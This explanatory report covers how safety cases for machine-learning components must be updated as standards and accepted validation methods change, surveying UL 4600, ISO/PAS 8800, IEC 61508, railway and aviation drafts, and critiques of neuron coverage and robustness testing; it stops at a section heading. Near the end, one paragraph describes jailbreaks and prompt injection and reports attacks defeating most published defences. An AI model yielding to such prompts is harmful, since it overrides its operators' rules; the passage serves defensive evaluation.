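# Updating safety cases when accepted machine-learning validation methods change

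## What is a safety case, and what is an accepted validation method?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the idea took its modern form in the 1970s, when engineers began to ask for an explicit argument for how a system's design and tests establish its safety. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) names nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose rules now require a safety case. In June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations extended this requirement to driverless cars.

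Many of these systems now contain machine learning (ML), software that learns its behaviour from data. To show that the learned part is good enough for its intended use, a developer needs a validation method, which is a procedure for checking this. Standards bodies and regulators list the methods they accept and revise those lists, often while older systems are still in service.

### Claim, argument and evidence

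Suppose a car brakes automatically for pedestrians. A camera sends images to an ML component, the detector, which draws a box around each person it finds, and other software decides whether to brake. The developer claims that the car is acceptably safe in its operating domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and users the claim is meant to cover.

Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the developer breaks it into smaller ones. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Their car-level requirement is that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. They make "correct position" measurable by requiring that the box the detector draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension,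 than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian.

The developer then gathers evidence. It runs the detector on photographs not used in training (a held-out test). It adds artificial fog to the photographs and records how thick the fog gets before detection fails (a robustness test). It also tests the complete braking system in a simulator.

The remaining part of the safety case, the argument, explains why these results support the claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this link the warrant. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a guide to such arguments for data-driven technology, gives the example of a knocking sound, which is good evidence that your friend is at the door if you expect your friend at that hour, and rather poor evidence otherwise. The held-out score supports the claim about the car if the photographs resemble what the car's camera will see and the development team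 never tuned the detector against them. The fog result supports it if artificial fog spoils a picture roughly as real fog does, and the simulation supports it if simulated pedestrians and brakes behave enough like real ones.

The validation method is part of this linking step. A 99% detection rate is evidence about performance on real streets only because it came from a procedure with a known rationale, such as testing on independent photographs drawn from the operating domain and scoring the results against careful labels. If engineers later lose confidence in that procedure, the same 99% rate supports the claim less strongly.

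In the argument templates by Paterson and colleagues, a developer who relies on testing to support the claim that a model meets its safety requirement must show that the testing was independent of development, that the results meet the requirement, that the test data suit the requirement's intent and that the test platform resembles the real one. In a separate box attached to the whole argument, the developer justifies its approach to verification by explaining why it trusted these methods and not others.

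Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a way to judge how much a result is worth. Write c for the claim and e for the evidence, and ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. One measure they recommend, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

which is positive for strong evidence, zero when the result is equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose near-copies of the test photographs had slipped into the training set. The detector would score well whether or not it could cope with new streets, the two probabilities would be almost equal, and the excellent score would be worth next to nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally advise putting actual numbers into the formula; they think "low", "medium" and "high" do most of the good.

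A defeater is a reason for doubt. The leaked photographs are an undercutting defeater because they break the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. If the car failed to see a pedestrian, that would be a rebutting defeater because it would count directly against the claim.

The field's vocabulary is inconsistent. Engineers traditionally separate verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it is fit for its purpose. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) keeps that distinction, and AMLAS classes held-out testing as verification. ML practitioners use "validation set" for data on which they tune a model, so it doesn't provide independent evidence. In the broad sense, a "validation method" is any procedure for finding out whether an ML component is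 good enough for its intended use, whatever its own discipline calls it.

### Why machine learning needs methods of its own

With conventional software, an engineer writes a requirement, traces it to the code that implements it, and tests the code against it. A reviewer can read the code and see whether it meets the requirement. The National Academies list the usual tools as static and dynamic analysis, model checking and requirements tracing, and warn that these may not be enough for ML.

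However, the code specifies very little of the behaviour. In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, the developer supplies examples that pair an input x with the right answer y. An unknown function f produced those answers, and training searches for a function h that approximates f. For the pedestrian detector, h is a network with many numerical settings, and no line of code corresponds to "pedestrian". The same program could be an excellent or a useless detector, depending on its settings.

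The training data in effect serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete. A single high-definition video frame holds over six million values, so no collection of frames can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The network may also learn the wrong thing from the frames it does get. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied mainly on snow in the background to identify bears. Reviewing the code would not have revealed this problem, but testing the system on images of bears on grass would have.

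### The main kinds of validation evidence

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the ML component of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. Even though SMIRK's operating domain was deliberately very small, the case needed 34 items of evidence and documentation.

Held-out testing measures errors on data that the developer kept apart from training. SMIRK's team used 139,526 images for internal tests, then a separate set for independent verification, and saved all the child pedestrians for that later set. Because the result is an average, it can hide poor performance under particular conditions. Testing by operating condition therefore splits the data into slices and examines each one. SMIRK's accuracy was consistent across its slices except the one with partly hidden pedestrians, where it was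 weaker.

Robustness testing degrades the inputs with fog, blur or changes an attacker might make, to find where performance becomes inadequate. In an illustrative example from Paterson and colleagues, a road-sign detector meets its requirement until fog reaches 0.5 on their scale. The developer still has to argue that fog in the operating domain stays below that level.

Calibration is how closely a component's confidence scores match how often it is right. The National Academies note that if a component gives a 0.99 probability that a pedestrian is heading for one of several spots, it must be right 99% of the time. This matters because the rest of the car may use the score to decide whether to slow down.

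Out-of-distribution detection adds a monitor that flags inputs too unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show what the monitor has to catch. A Chinese sign seen by a car meant for Europe lies outside the operating domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may have appeared too seldom in the training data for the model to learn it. In SMIRK, such a monitor cut false detections within 80 metres from 444 to 13, and without it the detector would have failed one of the project's own requirements. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 173 to 193. The monitor needs validating too, but according to the National Academies, any estimate of its accuracy assumes that future novelties will resemble the ones engineers thought of, and nobody can check this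 before release.

Coverage measures express how much of the operating domain the tests have exercised, and they need as much checking as test scores do. SMIRK's team varied six factors, among them the pedestrian's appearance, speed and crossing angle, which gave 2,430 possible combinations. The team reduced these to 25 scenarios with a technique that aims to include every pair of values at least once. But six appearances and five angles already make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot include every pair unless the team ruled some out.

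Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds, for example that changing an image by less than a set amount will not alter the network's output. Where it applies, it is the strongest evidence available. Paterson and colleagues judged in 2025 that it did not scale to many of the networks industry uses, and that mathematically convenient small changes may have little to do with the changes that matter on a road.

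Simulation tests the whole system, including in situations too dangerous to stage. Borg and colleagues found a good reason to test more than the detector. Their image tests count an oversized box around a pedestrian as an error, even though braking would be correct if that person were in the car's path. Field monitoring is the only method that collects evidence from actual use, but this evidence arrives only after release, when people are already exposed to the risk. Hodge and colleagues want systems in service to keep checking that their safety requirements hold and to log every violation, because a violation can invalidate the safety case.

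These categories overlap. For example, a fog test inside a simulator belongs to two of them. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort evidence into seven broader families, including expert judgement, and expect these to overlap too.

### Who accepts a method, and what the lists look like

The developer builds the system and owns its safety case. An independent assessor judges the case. In EU product law, the assessor is often a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated. The regulator sets or enforces the rules and in some industries grants the approval itself. The UN rules for automated driving have two versions, which divide these roles differently. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a government approval authority reviews the safety case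 under the binding regulation, while the parallel text, a template that countries may adopt, provides for a designated assessor.

An accepted method is one that a standard, a regulator or an assessor lists or recognises as a suitable source of evidence. Acceptance covers the method in general, so the developer must still show that it applied the method properly and that the method fits the claim. Lists of accepted methods differ in form and in how much they leave the developer to argue.

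The loosest is a checklist of topics that a safety case must address, such as robustness, without specifying how. ISO/PAS 8800, the international document on AI safety in road vehicles, largely takes this form. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes it as strict about objectives and process but non-prescriptive about how a developer meets them.

The graded tables in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, are more definite. They rate techniques from "not recommended" to "highly recommended", depending on the required integrity, which is roughly how much risk the function has to remove. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission.

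Aviation regulators publish acceptable means of compliance alongside their rules. A rule states an outcome, and the companion document describes a way of reaching it that the regulator has agreed in advance to accept. An applicant may propose a different way, but must then show that it satisfies the rule.

The last form is a set of officially recognised standards. An authority publishes a list of standards by number and treats conformity with them as proof, or at least good evidence, that a product meets its requirements. *Appropriate Test Standards*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, is a conventional example, with entries for medical electrical equipment and commercial laundry machines. If the American National Standards Institute has approved a standard, a laboratory that OSHA recognises for that standard may use the latest version even if OSHA lists an older one, so the accepted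 method can change without any change to the list.

Some rules hardly use a list at all. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the UN regulations as setting a shared method for validating automated vehicles. But according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The forum adopted the rules on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Under such rules, whether a method is acceptable depends a good deal on the person reading the safety case.

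## What do current standards list, and who changes the lists?

As of late 2026, standards list very few accepted methods for validating ML components. The documents for road vehicles list topics to consider and duties to perform. The general standard for safety-related electronics and the railway software standard grade individual techniques, but their entries on AI contain little more than a warning. The aviation document has been in draft for years. Committees are revising most of these texts, so it matters which edition a safety case cites.

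### UL 4600: prompts for autonomous products

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, it grew out of an event that Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US safety organisation, held in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. "We're standardizing the safety case," said Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's lead technical contributor. A company may use any sensors and software, but it must follow UL's rules when arguing that the vehicle is safe.

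Each clause of UL 4600 opens with a requirement, followed by a list of prompt elements. These are hazards, conditions or pitfalls that the developer should consider, such as lightning striking a moving car or black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. Each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that companies see the document's length (281 pages in the first edition) and wrongly assume they must do everything in it, when they only have to deal with the items that matter for their vehicle.

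Prompts serve a different purpose from the techniques in a graded table. The prompt about tyre treads, for example, is a reminder that a camera may miss them, but it doesn't specify how many pictures of treads to collect, which score to compute or what score would be good enough. In the scope statement of the current edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), UL warns that its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient and that the prompt lists are non-exhaustive. It expects design teams to add their own items, so a developer who has worked through every prompt may still have more to do.

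UL published the first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), on 1 April 2020 and expected to update it about once a year. Its prompts centre on light road vehicles. The second edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), published on 15 March 2022, revised the requirements on the safety case, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking. It also added a requirement that an authorised operator or occupant can always get out safely on demand. The third edition, of March 2023, added examples for trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Updates then slowed, and the third edition was still the latest on sale in June 2026. UL's summaries of the two revisions mention no changes to ML validation methods.

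### ISO/PAS 8800: duties for AI in cars

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the ML component more directly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in December 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which a committee can issue faster than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in ordinary production vehicles and concentrates on machine learning, but its scope statement excludes the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

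*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a stop-sign detector and summarizes its verification and validation requirements. The developer must produce evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and grounds for confidence that it has no unintended functions. The developer must test the components that can run alone, then the integrated system. The test cases must adequately cover the system's specified inputs, and each needs pass/fail criteria. The developer must also confirm that the original safety requirements hold once the AI system is inside the larger system.

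The document refers developers to the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the standard on failures in car electronics, which lists four methods for designing test cases. Testers analyse the requirements, pick inputs from each group that the software should treat alike, test at the edges of permitted ranges, and guess at likely errors from experience. All four come from conventional software testing and need some interpretation to apply to images, since nobody can say exactly where the edge of "stop sign" lies.

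The rest of the worked example comes from the developer's own choices. Hawkins uses an analysis of the whole vehicle to require that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. He then converts these requirements into one the ML team can test, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a composite score that falls when the detector misses signs, reports signs that aren't there or draws its boxes in the wrong place. The detector must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view.

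People outside the development team assemble the verification images and add combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. For robustness, Hawkins uses DeepCert, a technique from a 2021 research paper, and gets the same 0.5 fog limit as in Paterson and colleagues' road-sign example. Hawkins also wants the detector to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The 0.5 limit doesn't show that it does unless the developer also shows how well drivers see in equally thick fog.

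Neither these numbers nor DeepCert comes from ISO/PAS 8800. If researchers show that DeepCert misses an important kind of failure, every safety case that relies on it will be weaker, but ISO will not need to revise the document.

Developers also combine documents. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) pairs UL 4600's claim-based safety case with ISO 5083, which covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. A change to either document could then affect a safety case that uses both.

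ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, fourteen months after publication. The committee had begun preliminary work on splitting it into two new specifications, but abandoned both and on 7 October 2026 registered two projects for full International Standards instead. Part 1 will cover definitions and concepts, and Part 2 will cover general requirements for any AI technology. ISO describes Part 2 as a foundation for later parts on specific methods such as machine learning. In June 2026 the same committee's working group on AI also started a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Judging by its title, this could become the car industry's closest equivalent to a list of ML validation methods. However, technical reports are only informative, and developers cannot claim conformity with them.

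### IEC 61508: one old row and a new pointer

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current software part of IEC 61508 in 2010. Its graded table for choosing a software architecture has a row for "artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation on this technique at safety integrity level 1, the lowest of the four levels of required risk reduction, and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. The row covers AI that reacts to faults while a system runs, not a neural network that performs the safety function itself, such as a pedestrian detector. It is the only row in the table where a reader would look for guidance on such a network, and it is easy to mistake for a judgment on AI in general.

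The IEC has almost completed the third edition of IEC 61508. The first edition dates from 1998 and the second from 2010 (IEC, 2010). The final votes on part 1 (general requirements) and part 7 (the overview of techniques) closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The gaps between editions would then be twelve years and about seventeen years, with nearly all of deep learning's industrial history falling in the second.

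*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft software part that the committee circulated for a vote in February 2025, does not add a table of ML techniques. It covers AI only through references in the scope clause, which direct readers to guidance elsewhere. The draft's list of changes does not mention the old row, though the row no longer seems to have a purpose.

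The guidance elsewhere comes from a different committee, which ISO and the IEC run jointly for AI. It first produced a technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify extra methods that would make up the difference. For class III, nobody can yet identify such methods.

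The new edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes. In the draft of part 1 that BSI opened for comment, the standard applies unchanged to class I software, and to class II with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note that the integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. A developer with a large image network will therefore want to argue that it belongs in class II, and will need to persuade an assessor before they can discuss any test result.

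TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469, which described available methods. As a technical specification, TS 22440 can contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, part 1 sets requirements on methods, techniques and architectures, for use alongside the relevant safety standards. The committee registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. Comments on the draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. If TS 22440 is published after the third edition of IEC 61508, that edition will refer class II developers to a document that is not yet available.

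### The railway standard, before and after

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, published EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, in 2023. Like IEC 61508, it has a graded table of architecture techniques, and one row covers artificial intelligence and machine learning. In April 2026 CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces in part.

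| | EN 50716 in 2023 | Draft amendment, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of the AI and ML row | At basic integrity, the lowest level, no recommendation either way | Unchanged |
| Reach of the table | No statement about AI tools that help engineers write software | New text: the table is for functions that run in the finished system and does not directly apply to support tools or to producing data or source code |
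| Support tools whose models keep changing | No specific guidance | New text: record the versions of models and data, and consider keeping local copies so that results stay reproducible |
| Explanatory annex on AI and ML | One clause | A rewritten clause with separate parts on ML inside the software, its challenges, and AI-based tools, including generative AI |

The committee added guidance but did not remove any technique or change any grade. It said it wanted to clear up misunderstandings of the AI provisions, and it limited itself to broadly editorial changes. An engineer who uses a language model to draft test cases would benefit considerably, because the draft makes clear that the row does not forbid this. A company that wants to put a neural network into a train's safety function would be in the same position as in 2023.

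The committee said it did not relax the provisions because it considered AI standardisation for safety-critical uses to be at an early stage, without mature and widely accepted standards for verifying and validating such systems. In the rewritten annex, it names four challenges that existing techniques and those in development cannot confidently be expected to solve: making the training data complete and accurate enough, verifying software whose structure engineers cannot analyse, establishing that the software learned the right function, and dealing with adversarial attacks and software that learns correlations without causes.

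CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to respond to the draft, and iTeh Standards lists April 2027 as the publication date. Until then the 2023 text remains current, and the draft carries a warning not to cite it as a standard.

### Aviation: a process standard in draft

Airworthiness authorities rely on software standards that assume engineers can trace requirements to code, which trained networks do not allow. In 2019 SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, set up a joint committee to fill the gap. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee has published two preliminary reports, a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024. Its main document, ARP6983 / ED-324, will give guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain ML.

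EUROCAE opened the draft of ED-324 for public comment from August to mid-September 2025, and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development. Several companion reports will follow, including a supporting document and an analysis of what ED-324 leaves out on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EUROCAE has set a target of June 2027 for both.

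After the industry standard ED-324 is published, a regulator must still recognise it before it becomes an accepted method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did this for conventional airborne software by naming the industry standard in its acceptable means of compliance. For ML, EASA has commissioned a two-year research project from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find concrete means of compliance for "learning assurance", its term for evidence that a sound process produced the trained model. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, which includes draft acceptable means of compliance. Aviation developers therefore have to follow both ED-324 and EASA's proposal.

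### How a committee changes a list

The people who write these lists are mostly specialists whose employers have a stake in them. The UL panel that approved the first edition of UL 4600 had 31 members, from companies such as Uber, Nissan, Intel and Aurora as well as an insurer, a consumer safety group, universities and the US Department of Transportation. They voted after receiving hundreds of comments. The panel also decides what belongs in the document. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* explains that UL had a separate group drafting a standard for driverless trucks, but merged the two groups after that group's members concluded that trucks did not differ enough from cars to need their own standard.

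In ISO and the IEC, experts draft the text, and national bodies such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany vote on it. A member or committee first proposes a project, and the committee registers it. The new parts of ISO 8800 are at this stage. A working group then writes a committee draft and invites comments, which is the stage the examples for TS 22440 were at in April 2026. The national bodies then vote formally on a draft and later on a final draft. Part 1 of IEC 61508 completed the final-draft stage in November. For an International Standard, each of these two drafts needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026).

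A committee can also issue a publicly available specification instead of a full standard. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, which govern both organisations, this needs only a simple majority of the committee's voting members. The specification lasts three years, and the committee may extend it once by up to three more before it has to convert the document into a full standard or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 is now being converted. An ISO project can take three years from registration to publication, so the full standard may not arrive before 2028 or 2029. Its requirements may differ from those in the specification, because the text has to win a larger majority this time.

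A committee can reverse a change from one draft of a standard to the next. In an earlier draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, the committee changed the status of semi-formal methods, such as structured diagrams with partly defined meanings. In the 2025 draft, it restored the status they had in 2010. A developer who had rebuilt its procedures around the earlier draft would have had to rebuild them again.

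The same draft keeps every technique's old reference number, marks deleted techniques "Not Used", and puts new techniques in extra rows with new numbers. The drafters did this so that companies would not have to rewrite their compliance tools. It also means that a safety case's reference to a particular row will not come to mean something else without warning. The drafters moved traceability, which links each requirement to its design and tests, from the separate requirements for each development phase to a new table for activities that run through the whole project. An engineer comparing only the old tables might think they had dropped it.

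Organisations also differ in when they reopen a standard. UL keeps its American national standards under continuous maintenance, so people can propose a change at any time and the panel can approve it without waiting for a scheduled review. ISO reviews a full standard at least every five years. The IEC sets a stability date, and the committee undertakes not to change the document before then. The proposed date in the 2025 draft of the software part was 2028, so an edition published in early 2027 could be open to amendment within a year or two.

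The record suggests that these arrangements are a poor guide to how often a list will change. UL 4600, which is under continuous maintenance, had three editions in three years and then none for more than three. ISO's committee did not have to reconsider ISO/PAS 8800 until 2027 but decided to revise it much sooner. The National Academies observe that standards bodies usually update faster than regulators, but that neither is particularly fast, especially when countries have to agree on common timelines.

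### Why committees write topics, and what that costs

In conventional software, committees could grade techniques because engineers had used them for years and largely agreed on what each was good for. ML lacks that agreement, and its methods change faster than committees can vote on them. When UL wrote its first edition, the industry had not settled on a technology for driverless cars or a way to test them, so UL standardised the safety argument and left the choice of technology and methods open. CENELEC's railway committee, also lacking accepted methods, kept the restrictive row in its table and improved the explanation around it.

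The voting rules probably have the same effect. Three-quarters of the voting countries can agree much more easily that a developer must test robustness in fog than on a particular fog model and minimum score, especially if the choice favoured one country's manufacturers. No committee mentions this in its published reasons, but it would help explain why even ISO/PAS 8800, which is devoted to AI, names only old software-testing methods in its requirements for designing test cases.

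For a developer who wants certainty, the first drawback is that following the document does not settle the question. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, published by the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) in 2024, notes that UK authorities normally accept conformity with standards as the way to demonstrate that a well-established technology is safe. AI techniques differ greatly from the ones conventional standards recommend, and engineers have no generally agreed norms for good practice with AI, so developers have to make alternative safety arguments. In the stop-sign example, the developer would have to justify the 0.90, the choice of composite score and the use of DeepCert, each on its merits, to an assessor who may have preferred something else.

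The developer also cannot easily find out what assessors have accepted before. The UL 4600 process ends when an independent assessor signs off. The assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman recommends an outside firm. UL issues no special certificate, and a company need not announce that it conforms. "The only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman said. If an assessor rejects a weak simulation argument, the next developer to rely on a similar one may never hear of it.

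Broad wording also makes it hard to tell when accepted practice has changed. When CENELEC amends a graded table, it publishes a dated text that a developer can compare line by line with the previous version. But if the good practice behind a prompt or a general duty changes, the wording stays the same and no date marks the change. A fog test that satisfied an assessor in 2023 might not satisfy the same assessor in 2026 under the same edition of UL 4600.

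Naming techniques also has drawbacks, as the old row in IEC 61508 shows. Since 2010, a developer with strong evidence for a neural network at level 2 has had to deal with a "not recommended" rating written for a different use of AI, and better testing could not change that rating until the next edition. Under UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800, the same developer could have adopted a better method as soon as it existed.

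ISO plans to keep the general requirements of its 8800 series stable and cover particular methods in later parts and technical reports, so that the committee could update the methods without reopening everything else. How much certainty this gives developers will depend on where the methods are published. A developer can conform to a numbered part that contains requirements, but must still justify using a method that appears only in a technical report.

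## Why do validation methods for machine learning go out of date?

Researchers may lose confidence in a validation method because they find that a measure is only weakly related to the faults it was meant to reveal, that a test was too easy to pass, or that the test data were flawed. A better method may also become practical and make the usual one look weak. Sometimes the method still works on the models it was designed for, but developers now build different ones.

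### Neuron coverage, a measure that did not track faults

Software testers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs at least once during testing. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs. Testers learn almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage, though, because the same code handles every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single randomly chosen input gave 100% code coverage in most of the networks they tested.

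They proposed neuron coverage instead. A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number in response to an input. A neuron counts as covered if its output, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (number of covered neurons) / (number of neurons)

The score depends heavily on t, which the tester picks. For example, a six-neuron network in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) scores 0.67 when t is 0 and 0.17 when t is 0.75.

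Pei and colleagues argued for neuron coverage using the example of a network that tells faces from cars. One neuron might respond to noses and another to the colour red. Random photographs will rarely activate both strongly, so if the network mistakes clowns for cars, ordinary testing will probably miss it. Their tool altered images until similar networks disagreed about them, while also trying to activate more neurons. On 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, its tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs and exposed thousands of errors. One steering network correctly turned left when shown a photograph, but steered into the guardrail when the tool darkened it slightly.

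But the tool was looking for disagreement and coverage at the same time, so it was unclear which had found the errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that it was more likely the adversarial search, the deliberate hunt for inputs that fool the network. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cited experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% neuron coverage, and reported that errors kept turning up after that point, so a tester who stopped there would have missed them.

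Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, then tested the link on a larger scale. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each one with three methods, and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks in total. They calculated eight measures of coverage and two of robustness for every network. Coverage and robustness were only weakly related, and raising coverage did not make the networks more robust. They pointed out that the analogy with software is weak because an engineer can fix the specific bug a test reveals, whereas developers usually improve a network by retraining it, and nothing guarantees that tests with higher coverage make better training data.

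Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, using attacks modified to raise neuron coverage by spreading activity over more neurons. Of 64 results relating coverage to the number of defects found, only two showed a strong positive link and 33 showed a negative one. Test suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images. The researchers warned against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, though they did not call it useless and noted that they had measured correlation rather than causation.

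Later results were mixed. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage measures are not a good indicator of fault detection. *NPC* (2022) reported that neuron coverage rose as test suites contained more natural errors, but not always when they contained more adversarial ones. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that coverage-driven testing was less effective than attacks that use the network's own gradients. However, retraining on those attacks did not repair the errors that coverage-driven testing had found, which suggests that the two approaches find partly different faults.

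Other researchers tried to repair the measure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed "neural coverage", which drops the threshold and measures how widely the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together. It outperformed earlier measures in that paper's experiments. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found that it lacks properties any coverage measure needs. For example, if two test inputs make a neuron output +10 and −10, the variance, on which neural coverage is based, is 100. Adding two more inputs that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the tester has run more tests.

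The inventors foresaw this problem and told testers to ignore any input that lowers the score, but this rule makes the score depend on the order of the inputs. If the ±5 inputs come first, the tester keeps all four and the score is 62.5. If the ±10 inputs come first, the tester discards the ±5 inputs and the score is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

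Kim and colleagues also questioned how the inventors had judged their measure. The inventors had assumed that certain test suites were better than others and checked whether the measure ranked them that way. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately damaged versions of a network. The supposedly better suite detected 44 of them and the supposedly worse one detected 46. They recommend judging coverage measures by the faults that test suites reveal, but note that nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks.

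After nine years of research, a high neuron-coverage score is poor evidence that testing was sufficient, which is what a safety case would normally need it to show. A low score may still indicate behaviour that the tests have not exercised.

### Robustness tests that were too weak

To show that a network withstands deliberate manipulation, testers try to fool it and report how often they fail, so the result is only as reliable as their attempts are strong.

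In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading ML conference had accepted that year. Under stronger evaluation, six failed completely and one failed partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues overcame thirteen more. The inventors of these defences knew about the earlier failures and had tried to test against attacks tailored to their own designs, but their tests were still too weak.

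In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein responded by combining several attacks into a fixed, standard test that needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. The test became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. According to the National Academies, the best models on this well-established benchmark had not got much above 70% robust accuracy by 2025.

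A standard package sets a minimum, and a network that passes it may still have failures that the package cannot find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which one set of 60 questions uses artificial networks, some of which contain failures that standard attacks have difficulty finding. The overall winner found 45 of these failures, while a deliberately basic tool that searches with one widely used attack found none. Failures in real networks may be easier to find, but a developer who ran only that attack on these networks would have reported no failures.

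The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Under stronger evaluation, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

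### Test data that mislead

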